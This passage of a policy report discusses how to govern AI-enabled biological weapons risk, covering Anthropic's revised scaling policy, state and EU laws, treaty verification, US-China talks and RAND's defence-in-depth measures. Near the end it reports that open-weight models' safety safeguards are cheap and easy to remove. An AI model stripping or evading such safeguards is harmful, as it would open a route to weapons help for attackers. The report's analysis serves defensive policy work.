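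Companies also compete for staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, losing recruits would work like a fine on a company that did not restrict. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and candidates can reward only the safeguards they know about.

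### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

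Anthropic (2026) explains that its danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, using biology as the example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It adds that laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act.

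Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety, and says one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that called the highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

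Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. This stated motive differs somewhat from the one in the example, where a company drops its restrictions because it gains by doing so. But Anthropic's decision also protects its revenue, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason matters.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company would extend those protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not defeat the safeguards or steal the model, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

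Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. A model's ability to help develop a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

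### What the critics say

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at GovAI, say they were initially negative about the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would also have been a credible public warning, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would attract less attention. They fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason.

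They became more positive after studying the details. A footnote in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, so the pledge was always conditional. They think being honest about this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. Anthropic also added regular reports on overall risk, though it will mostly be judging itself.

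The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies to coordinate with one another and with governments.

In the example, broken promises could mean that the regulator needs a higher fine. Suppose the fine is 1.2, so that a company restricts only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. If broken promises reduce that confidence to 60%, the regulator needs a fine above 1.4. Anthropic's reasons justify making a burdensome promise conditional, but they are a weaker excuse for having let people believe that the promise was firm. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that belief.

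Williams and Freund add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei partly answers them by proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

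The case fits the example only partly, because competition did not lead Anthropic to drop its chemical and biological protections as well. Anthropic kept them because the burden was manageable, and it says that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. This suggests that companies can keep safeguards under competition when the burden is small, but that more burdensome safeguards need to be backed by a penalty or by good evidence that rivals have them too.

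### What the current agreements and laws require

The table compares two voluntary agreements and three laws.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | CBRN risk | Who checks | Penalty | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | Companies decide which severe risks to cover | Mostly the companies | None | Voluntary |
| White House accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Names biosecurity; companies choose the safeguards | Internal monitors, board committees and outside auditors | None | Voluntary |
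| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The code lists CBRN among the risks to assess | EU AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use over 10²⁶ training operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons | State attorney general; an emergency office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
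| New York's RAISE Act | Similar large developers | Includes CBRN weapons | State attorney general and an office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The table omits Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier models. Companies should check its current text and status with the state.

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Anthropic signed this commitment, and its new policy is in tension with it, but nobody has the authority to decide whether the company broke it.

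The frameworks that followed leave companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. Many improvements are already feasible, since at least one competitor has adopted each of them.

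The White House accord asks for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi points out that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. An accord without penalties cannot directly change the companies' choices in the example. But credible auditors could show each company what the others were doing, and a modest legal fine might then be enough to change those choices.

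The state fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin, takes in $1 million in less than a day. The EU's 3% fine is about 11 days of worldwide revenue, which is large enough for a board to notice.

California's fines mainly apply to companies that fail to publish a framework, follow it or report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the law could discourage companies from making the specific promises that would be most useful. Anthropic already meets its legal duties through a document separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so a court might not examine that policy.

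The EU's code comes closest to the rule in the example, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to comply with the Act and can choose other ways to show that it does.

### The case against overlapping rules

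Companies that operate in many places complain about having to follow different laws in each. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a trade association counted 1,134 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that replacing state laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

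The states' different reporting rules give the companies a better argument than that estimate does. California generally requires a report of a serious incident within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. After an incident involving a biological weapon, the people writing these reports might be the same ones trying to fix the model. Each report could also describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, and sending it to more offices makes a leak more likely.

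The paperwork does little for safety, either. Companies pay for it whether or not they restrict dangerous capabilities, so it lowers their profits without making restriction more attractive. Overlapping penalties do make restriction more attractive, because each regulator might catch an offender that another missed, and their fines can add up.

The count of 131 also overstates the problem for frontier developers because it includes all AI laws. The main frontier bills are similar. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a proposed Utah law and the main bill in the House of Representatives both use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill, which died in the state senate.

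President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a civil liberties group's objection that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to cancel state laws. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding them.

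The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors outlined a revision that would set a national minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would go further, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

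Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January 2027, under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says states may move faster than Congress.

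The case for replacing state laws with a single national rule is strong if Congress gives a federal agency the power to block a dangerous model and impose large fines. If Congress only repeats California's disclosure duties, states should remain free to do more. In either case, regulators could accept one incident report in a common format, which would remove much of the duplicated work without weakening any law.

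### Universities and small developers

These instruments do little about most biological AI tools. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about one-fiftieth of the threshold in California and in the House bill. University laboratories also fall below the $500 million annual revenue threshold. The EU's rules for frontier models apply to general-purpose models, and the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

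Legislators could lower the computing threshold, but a threshold low enough to cover Evo 2 would also cover many ordinary chatbots. Computing power is a poor guide to biological risk, because a small model trained on unusually sensitive data may be more dangerous than a large one trained on public data. A law could instead use risk levels like NTI's, but legislators would need to make them much more precise.

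Grant conditions could work sooner. A funder could require scientists to assess a tool's risk before training it and to use managed access if the risk is high. It could hold back the final payment until they complied, and refuse further grants to a laboratory that broke the agreement. If every applicant faced the same condition, a careful laboratory would not lose a grant to one that promised to publish everything. This would change academic incentives much as the fine changes the companies' choices.

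A grant condition does not bind a start-up funded by private investors, or a scientist who improves the tool after the grant has ended. A new administration can also change it. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A statute would be harder to undo, but Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that a Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

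Procurement rules work better on companies than on universities. A health ministry could refuse to buy a biological design tool unless an independent laboratory had tested it and the seller controlled access to it. American states might keep this power even if Congress overrode their other rules, because the House bill contains an exception for state procurement. Most academic developers give their tools away, so a purchasing rule would not affect them. But many need computing time, and governments could attach similar conditions to the use of public supercomputers.

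A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. On the day Anthropic released its new policy, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than CBRN risk, but it shows why procurement rules for safety should be public and binding on the agencies that buy.

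Insurance is the least promising of the three. In principle, an insurer could charge developers less if they check their users and protect their model weights. But developers will not buy cover unless the law makes them liable for misuse, and insurers have no record of past losses to base prices on. It would also be very hard to prove that a particular freely downloaded tool had contributed to an attack.

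A pandemic could cost far more than any insurer could pay. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and since 1957 it has required reactor operators to carry insurance while limiting their liability by law. Unlike reactor operators, small developers such as doctoral students who post protein models online are numerous, unlicensed and unable to pay premiums, so insurance could at most supplement the conditions on their grants.

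## Getting countries to cooperate

Fines, grant conditions and purchasing rules work only within a government's reach. If one country makes a university restrict a biological AI tool, a laboratory elsewhere can still publish a similar one for anybody to download. A virus made with that tool would spread beyond the country that allowed the tool's release. Governments therefore have a reason to agree on common rules, but some suspect each other of building biological weapons.

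### What the existing treaties offer

Checks on nuclear weapons rely mainly on counting material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras, so a country cannot easily divert enough for a bomb unnoticed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

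The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar system. Members declare certain chemicals and the plants that make them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors. The treaty has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and they have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none ever has, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

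The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons completely but has no inspectors. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) describes this as a serious gap now that AI is adding to the risk. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats but would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Members are still supposed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, but many send none and nobody checks the rest. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto.

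No comparable treaty covers radiological weapons. The IAEA has a voluntary code on radioactive sources and runs a database where countries report lost or stolen material.

### What the treaty bodies have done about AI

The OPCW held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and asked a temporary working group of scientists to study what AI means for the chemical weapons treaty. OPCW members are also discussing AI. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, Britain said AI offers opportunities for verification but could also change the threat. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain asked members to update verification for new technology, including at a review conference in 2028. It also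 supported a proposed network of laboratories to identify biological toxins. Toxins fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, so the network would give the biological treaty a little of the technical support it lacks.

The IAEA has used machine learning to help inspectors search surveillance footage from nuclear sites. This may make existing checks faster, but it does not extend them to AI models. Safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, so they do not apply to a chatbot that explains how to use it.

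President Trump made the most ambitious proposal for the biological treaty in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. It could plausibly compare countries' declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, then flag laboratories where these did not match.

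Such software could help inspectors decide where to go, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. As an invented example, suppose five of 10,000 laboratories secretly worked on weapons, and the software caught four and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would list about 100 innocent laboratories alongside the four guilty ones. Without visits, nobody could tell the guilty from the innocent, and a guilty government could point to the mistakes. Countries would also want to know who had trained the software and on what data, but that information would help a cheat avoid detection.

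In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and its topics included verification and scientific advice. As of November 2026, the treaty still had no inspection body. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has held its own discussions alongside the official ones, on topics ranging from scientific advice to practical tools (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) wants new measures to cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and military equipment.

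The treaty's next review conference is due by the end of 2027. A standing panel of scientists seems a more realistic goal than an inspectorate, because a panel wouldn't require countries to open their laboratories. But members decide by consensus, so one country could block even the panel.

### Secret programmes and difficult inspections

The Soviet Union helped write the biological treaty and then broke it by running Biopreparat. Accusations have continued since. Britain says Russia used a nerve agent on British soil in 2018 and is using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies this and has accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States denies.

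Countries even disagree about how to investigate an attack. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate when a country alleges the use of chemical or biological weapons. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of the procedures, according to the Russian state media report *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (Sputnik, 2026). The core procedures date from 1990, so updating them is reasonable. But a review would also give countries accused of using such weapons a chance to weaken the investigations.

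This distrust directly affects work on AI. A government will not share a test of an AI model with a country it suspects of having a weapons programme, because the test can reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Each side also wants the strongest biological AI tools for its own defence, which the other may see as preparation for an attack.

Inspections would not easily settle these suspicions. Counting material achieves little because a few cells can grow into a large stock. Ordinary industry also uses much of the same equipment. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that earlier efforts considered restrictions on breweries. He also mentions the Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that the United States bombed in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. Lewis says the suspected weapons were biological, although American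 officials said at the time that they had found an ingredient of a nerve agent. Either way, the case shows how badly a government can misjudge a factory from a distance.

AI models are even harder to inspect. A country could copy one onto a disk. Training a specialised biological model also takes far less computing power than training a leading chatbot, so inspectors would probably learn little about such models by counting computer chips.

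### Export controls and unequal access

The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using these chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

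Chip controls may slow a rival's general-purpose models, but they are much less suited to slowing biological AI tools, which need fewer chips. They also make the rival less willing to cooperate on anything else. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new limits to test the already fragile relationship between the two countries.

The controls also affect countries they do not target. A university in Brazil or Malaysia might have to wait for computing power because the American government is worried about China. Access to models is uneven too. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories, for instance, covers only American universities.

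Some poorer countries have long complained that richer countries' export controls break a promise in the Biological Weapons Convention, which commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories. It objected that foreign companies would use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Indonesia had a good argument about fairness, but withholding the samples deprived other countries of information about a dangerous virus.

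A framework for AI could provoke the same reaction. If Indonesian laboratories supplied viral data for a model that only American and European scientists could use, the laboratories would have little reason to keep supplying data. Countries that contribute data should therefore get accredited access to the resulting tools, free computing time to run them and a share of any vaccines. Every additional user creates some risk of misuse, but properly vetting users in poorer countries is a better response than excluding them.

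Poorer countries also need to be present when others write the rules. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, from the Geneva-based organisation INHR and the American think tank CNAS, came from a dialogue whose participants included Americans, Chinese, Russians and Indians. Fifteen organisations endorsed its 20 recommendations. Four were based at least partly in China, one in India and one partly in Guinea, but none was from Latin America.

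### Moving work to a laxer country

Strict rules could drive research abroad. Moving laboratory work would be slow and expensive, because scientists would have to relocate equipment and staff and get new permits. Computer work can move in an afternoon; for example, a developer whose university forbids the release of a model could ask a foreign collaborator to publish it.

One way to stop developers from avoiding rules by moving abroad is to attach the rules to something they will still need there. A funder can set conditions on its grants in any country, and a journal can apply one policy to all its authors. A health ministry can require the same safeguards of foreign suppliers as of domestic ones. Only a law in the country where they work can bind developers who don't need the funding, publication or sales.

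### How open-weight models get around national rules

A country can make its companies vet every user of a powerful general-purpose model, but this has little effect once a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally powerful one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when it is safe to publish the weights of an advanced model. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly adapted its models for military purposes.

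The effect of a national rule depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so seven months is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones more recently.

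Scores from September 2026 suggest that a gap remained between open-weight and closed models. Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index of general ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, SiliconANGLE reported. The closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the same index. The difference of about 12 points can't easily be converted into months of lag, and a general index may be a poor guide to ability in biology.

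If the lag is about seven months, a national access rule gives defenders about seven months to look for weaknesses in DNA screening and start fixing them. That is too short to pass most laws or stockpile new medicines. The rule therefore works best if the company gives vaccine designers and DNA manufacturers early access to the restricted model. It would give defenders no extra time to prepare for the many biological AI tools that are already open.

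The number of countries involved also matters. Suppose ten countries each had a developer able to publish a dangerous model, and each country independently had a 90% chance of preventing publication. The chance that all ten would succeed is 35%, compared with 81% for two countries. Few countries currently produce leading open-weight models. The three highest-scoring models in Xiaomi's comparison were Chinese, and several American companies, including Meta, have published weights. An agreement between China and the United States would therefore address much of the problem, though it would not cover developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral.

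### Is an agreement realistic?

Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. He says countries must first share a sense of danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and then agree that they need to act.

The history of biological weapons only partly supports Lewis's argument. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and three years later countries agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention without first going through a near miss as terrifying as the Cuban missile crisis. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on it. Lewis's argument is therefore stronger against a treaty that needs intrusive inspections than against agreements in general.

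Lewis also wrote, on 31 August 2026, that China and Russia seemed unwilling to seriously discuss AI's risks. The United States and China began a dialogue less than a month later. This weakens his claim about China, although the two countries have not announced any agreement on biology.

He is more convincing when he argues against starting at the UN, because each additional country makes agreement harder. He also opposes giving companies equal standing with states. That seems right for decisions about treaties, but governments would still need companies at the talks to explain what their models can do.

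Lewis warns that China might use negotiations to slow American progress. He says that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. China would likewise see a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models as an American attempt to gain an advantage, because the ban would fall mainly on Chinese companies. It would probably want something in return, such as access to closed American models for Chinese public health laboratories.

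Lewis's weakest argument is that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to control that AI changes little. Many novices in Active Site's trial could not complete even harmless laboratory tasks, so making a weapon is not easy for everyone. The risk of infecting one's own side may deter an army, but it would not deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible. Lewis is also wrong that biological weapons have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

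By contrast, Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that open models endanger every country, so the United States and China should cooperate on this narrow subject. He wants the United States to watch online forums for signs of people developing harmful models and to remain open to exchanging intelligence with China. He also wants common standards to stop laboratories and companies from making dangerous agents for customers.

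Exchanging intelligence would be difficult because a warning may reveal how an agency obtained the information. Shared screening standards are more practical because a Chinese DNA manufacturer and an American one could check orders in the same way without either government disclosing a secret. An attacker refused by one company would then find it harder to order from the other. Shared screening would also help against misuse of AI models that are already public.

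Goldsmith goes further and says that the unchecked spread of these models is in no state's interest. No government would benefit from a terrorist having a pandemic virus, but a government may still benefit from publishing models, because they attract customers and make other countries depend on its technology. It gets most of that benefit, while the whole world shares the risk. Countries therefore face much the same prisoner's dilemma as the two AI companies in the earlier example.

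An agreement not to publish certain weights would be easier to verify than most arms agreements, because violations would be public rather than hidden. The United States and China could each see whether the other's companies were keeping to the agreement and respond if they were not. The agreement would not cover secret military models, and a government might claim that a release was a leak. But Lewis's objection about verification is much less serious when the aim is only to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

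### China's own rules

China already regulates AI companies and biological research. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models that serve the public. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focus more on matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. A national safety framework published in September 2025 lists the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as one of AI's risks, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

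The biological rules have more force. Under China's Biosecurity Law, in effect since 2021, only organisations legally established in China may carry out medium- or high-risk biotechnology research, and they must register it or get approval. Chinese scientists also helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for codes of conduct. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, has endorsed the guidelines.

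China therefore has much of what it would need to restrict dangerous biological models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether its companies test their open-weight models for weapons-related abilities before release, or what the government would do if a model failed. American rules have a similar gap, since no federal law stops a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

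The Chinese and US governments met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current dialogue began during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

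Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the US-China talks as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference in names is harmless, but the two sides have also left more important terms undefined. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said they both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing. When a journalist asked what those safeguards would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz).

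The leaders also disagree about what the dialogue should lead to. Xi wants the countries to coordinate to keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, says both countries worry that someone could use AI to develop biological weapons. But neither government has announced a measure specifically about that risk.

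US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of the American aims, saying he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri also wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before release.

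The main result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor this. The agreement might reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, but it does nothing to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists.

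The two sides had confirmed that the November exchange would be on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. No published report appears to confirm that it took place, although that does not mean it was cancelled.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks is a weakness. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the first round, are economic officials, and nobody has announced a role for health agencies or biologists. A dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt talks about a pandemic. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But both presidents care about trade and have met repeatedly to discuss it, so AI at least gets their attention. A separate group of scientists could continue meeting if the trade talks broke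 down.

### Where to start

Governments can start cooperating without a treaty. The table compares five possible steps by how much governments would need to trust each other.

| Step | What each government would do | Main risk of taking part | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Agree on terms such as "novice" and "serious incident" | Negotiators choose wording that suits their own companies | Very low |
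| Incident channel | Name an office that sends and receives warnings | A warning tells a rival about a weakness | Low |
| Joint tests | Run the same tests and compare results | The questions reveal what is difficult about making a weapon | Medium |
| Mutual recognition of vetted researchers | Accept another country's checks on its scientists | A government vouches for people in its own weapons programme | High |
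| Treaty verification | Let foreign inspectors into laboratories | Inspectors learn commercial and military secrets, or miss a secret programme | Very high |

Countries need to agree on definitions first because the incident channel depends on them. If American officials think a "serious incident" means an attack, and Chinese officials think it also includes a successful test of a dangerous model, the Americans will not report such a test when the Chinese expect them to. The INHR/CNAS recommendations include a short glossary that could save some time. It defines biosecurity and two kinds of AI model, but not "incident" or "capability of concern", which are harder to agree on.

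The two governments also need to decide how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. One precedent is the convention that countries adopted within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which requires them to report a nuclear accident if the radiation could seriously affect another country. An AI version could require a warning when a company finds that a model already available abroad gives serious help with a weapon. The warning would name the model and the kind of harm but leave out the method. The two offices could practise with invented incidents before a real one occurs.

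Friendlier governments have begun testing AI models together. The international network of AI safety institutes has run several joint tests, on subjects including languages, false statements and cybersecurity. The American and British institutes have also tested models together for biological risks. China is outside the network, but Chinese experts belong to NTI's evaluation group.

The easiest joint test between the United States and China would use open-weight models. Scientists in both countries could download the same model, run the same harmless questions and compare scores without access to each other's secret systems. If the scores differed, they could find out why. The INHR/CNAS recommendations sensibly add that testers should use safe substitutes in the laboratory when checking a model's answers would otherwise mean making something dangerous.

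Mutual recognition could start between countries that already trust each other's regulators. For example, Britain could accept Canada's checks on a virologist, and a regional African health body could vouch for the Zambian laboratory described earlier. Mutual recognition would be much harder between the United States and China. One case Anthropic disclosed involved a proposal for work at a military research institute, and no American company would accept such an applicant just because a foreign government had approved them. A limited version might cover only civilian hospitals and public health laboratories and still let each company refuse applicants.

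Full verification of the Biological Weapons Convention is probably many years away, if it happens at all, but countries can still let others see more than the treaty requires. Several European members have invited foreign experts to visit their laboratories, and similar visits could include the computers and biological AI tools their scientists use. A visit arranged by the host country cannot prove that the country has no secret programme elsewhere, but experts from both sides would get practice examining these tools together and learn which questions an inspector should ask.

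## Checking whether the framework lowers the risk

A country could adopt every access rule described so far and still not know whether an attack had become less likely. Suppose a managed access scheme rejects an attacker, who then downloads an open model that is nearly as good. The scheme has worked as designed but has barely reduced the risk. If a DNA manufacturer later refuses the attacker's order, the access scheme contributed little to stopping the attack. An evaluator therefore has to consider every obstacle an attacker would face in obtaining a weapon.

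### RAND's nine measures

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026), published in August, treats access rules as one part of a larger defence. According to RAND's summary, carried by Homeland Security Newswire, the researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then examined how nine measures would make those steps harder. Defence in depth means making an attacker get past several barriers, since any single one may fail.

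The lead author, Steph Guerra, said on a RAND podcast (2026) that her team focused on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. A measure that does little against an event that large might still prevent a smaller attack, such as one with a toxin.

| Aim | Measures | Against a lone attacker | Against a state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
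| Manage access to information | Three, including safeguards for open-weight models and managed access to sensitive AI tools | Useful if the person depends on tools that others host | Weak, because a state can employ experts and train its own models |
| Disrupt access to materials | One: wider screening of biological products and the people who buy them | Probably the strongest barrier | Weak, because a state can make its own materials |
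| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Useful, especially if the person makes several attempts | Limited, because much of the work can stay on the state's own computers |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Uncertain, because the person may not care about being caught | Probably the most useful |

RAND draws the broad distinction between the two kinds of attacker, but the detailed entries in the last two columns are inferences from it.

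In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state. They may not stop every lone actor either. Her team tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in ability to the leading closed models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. The weakness of these safeguards makes barriers to obtaining materials more important.

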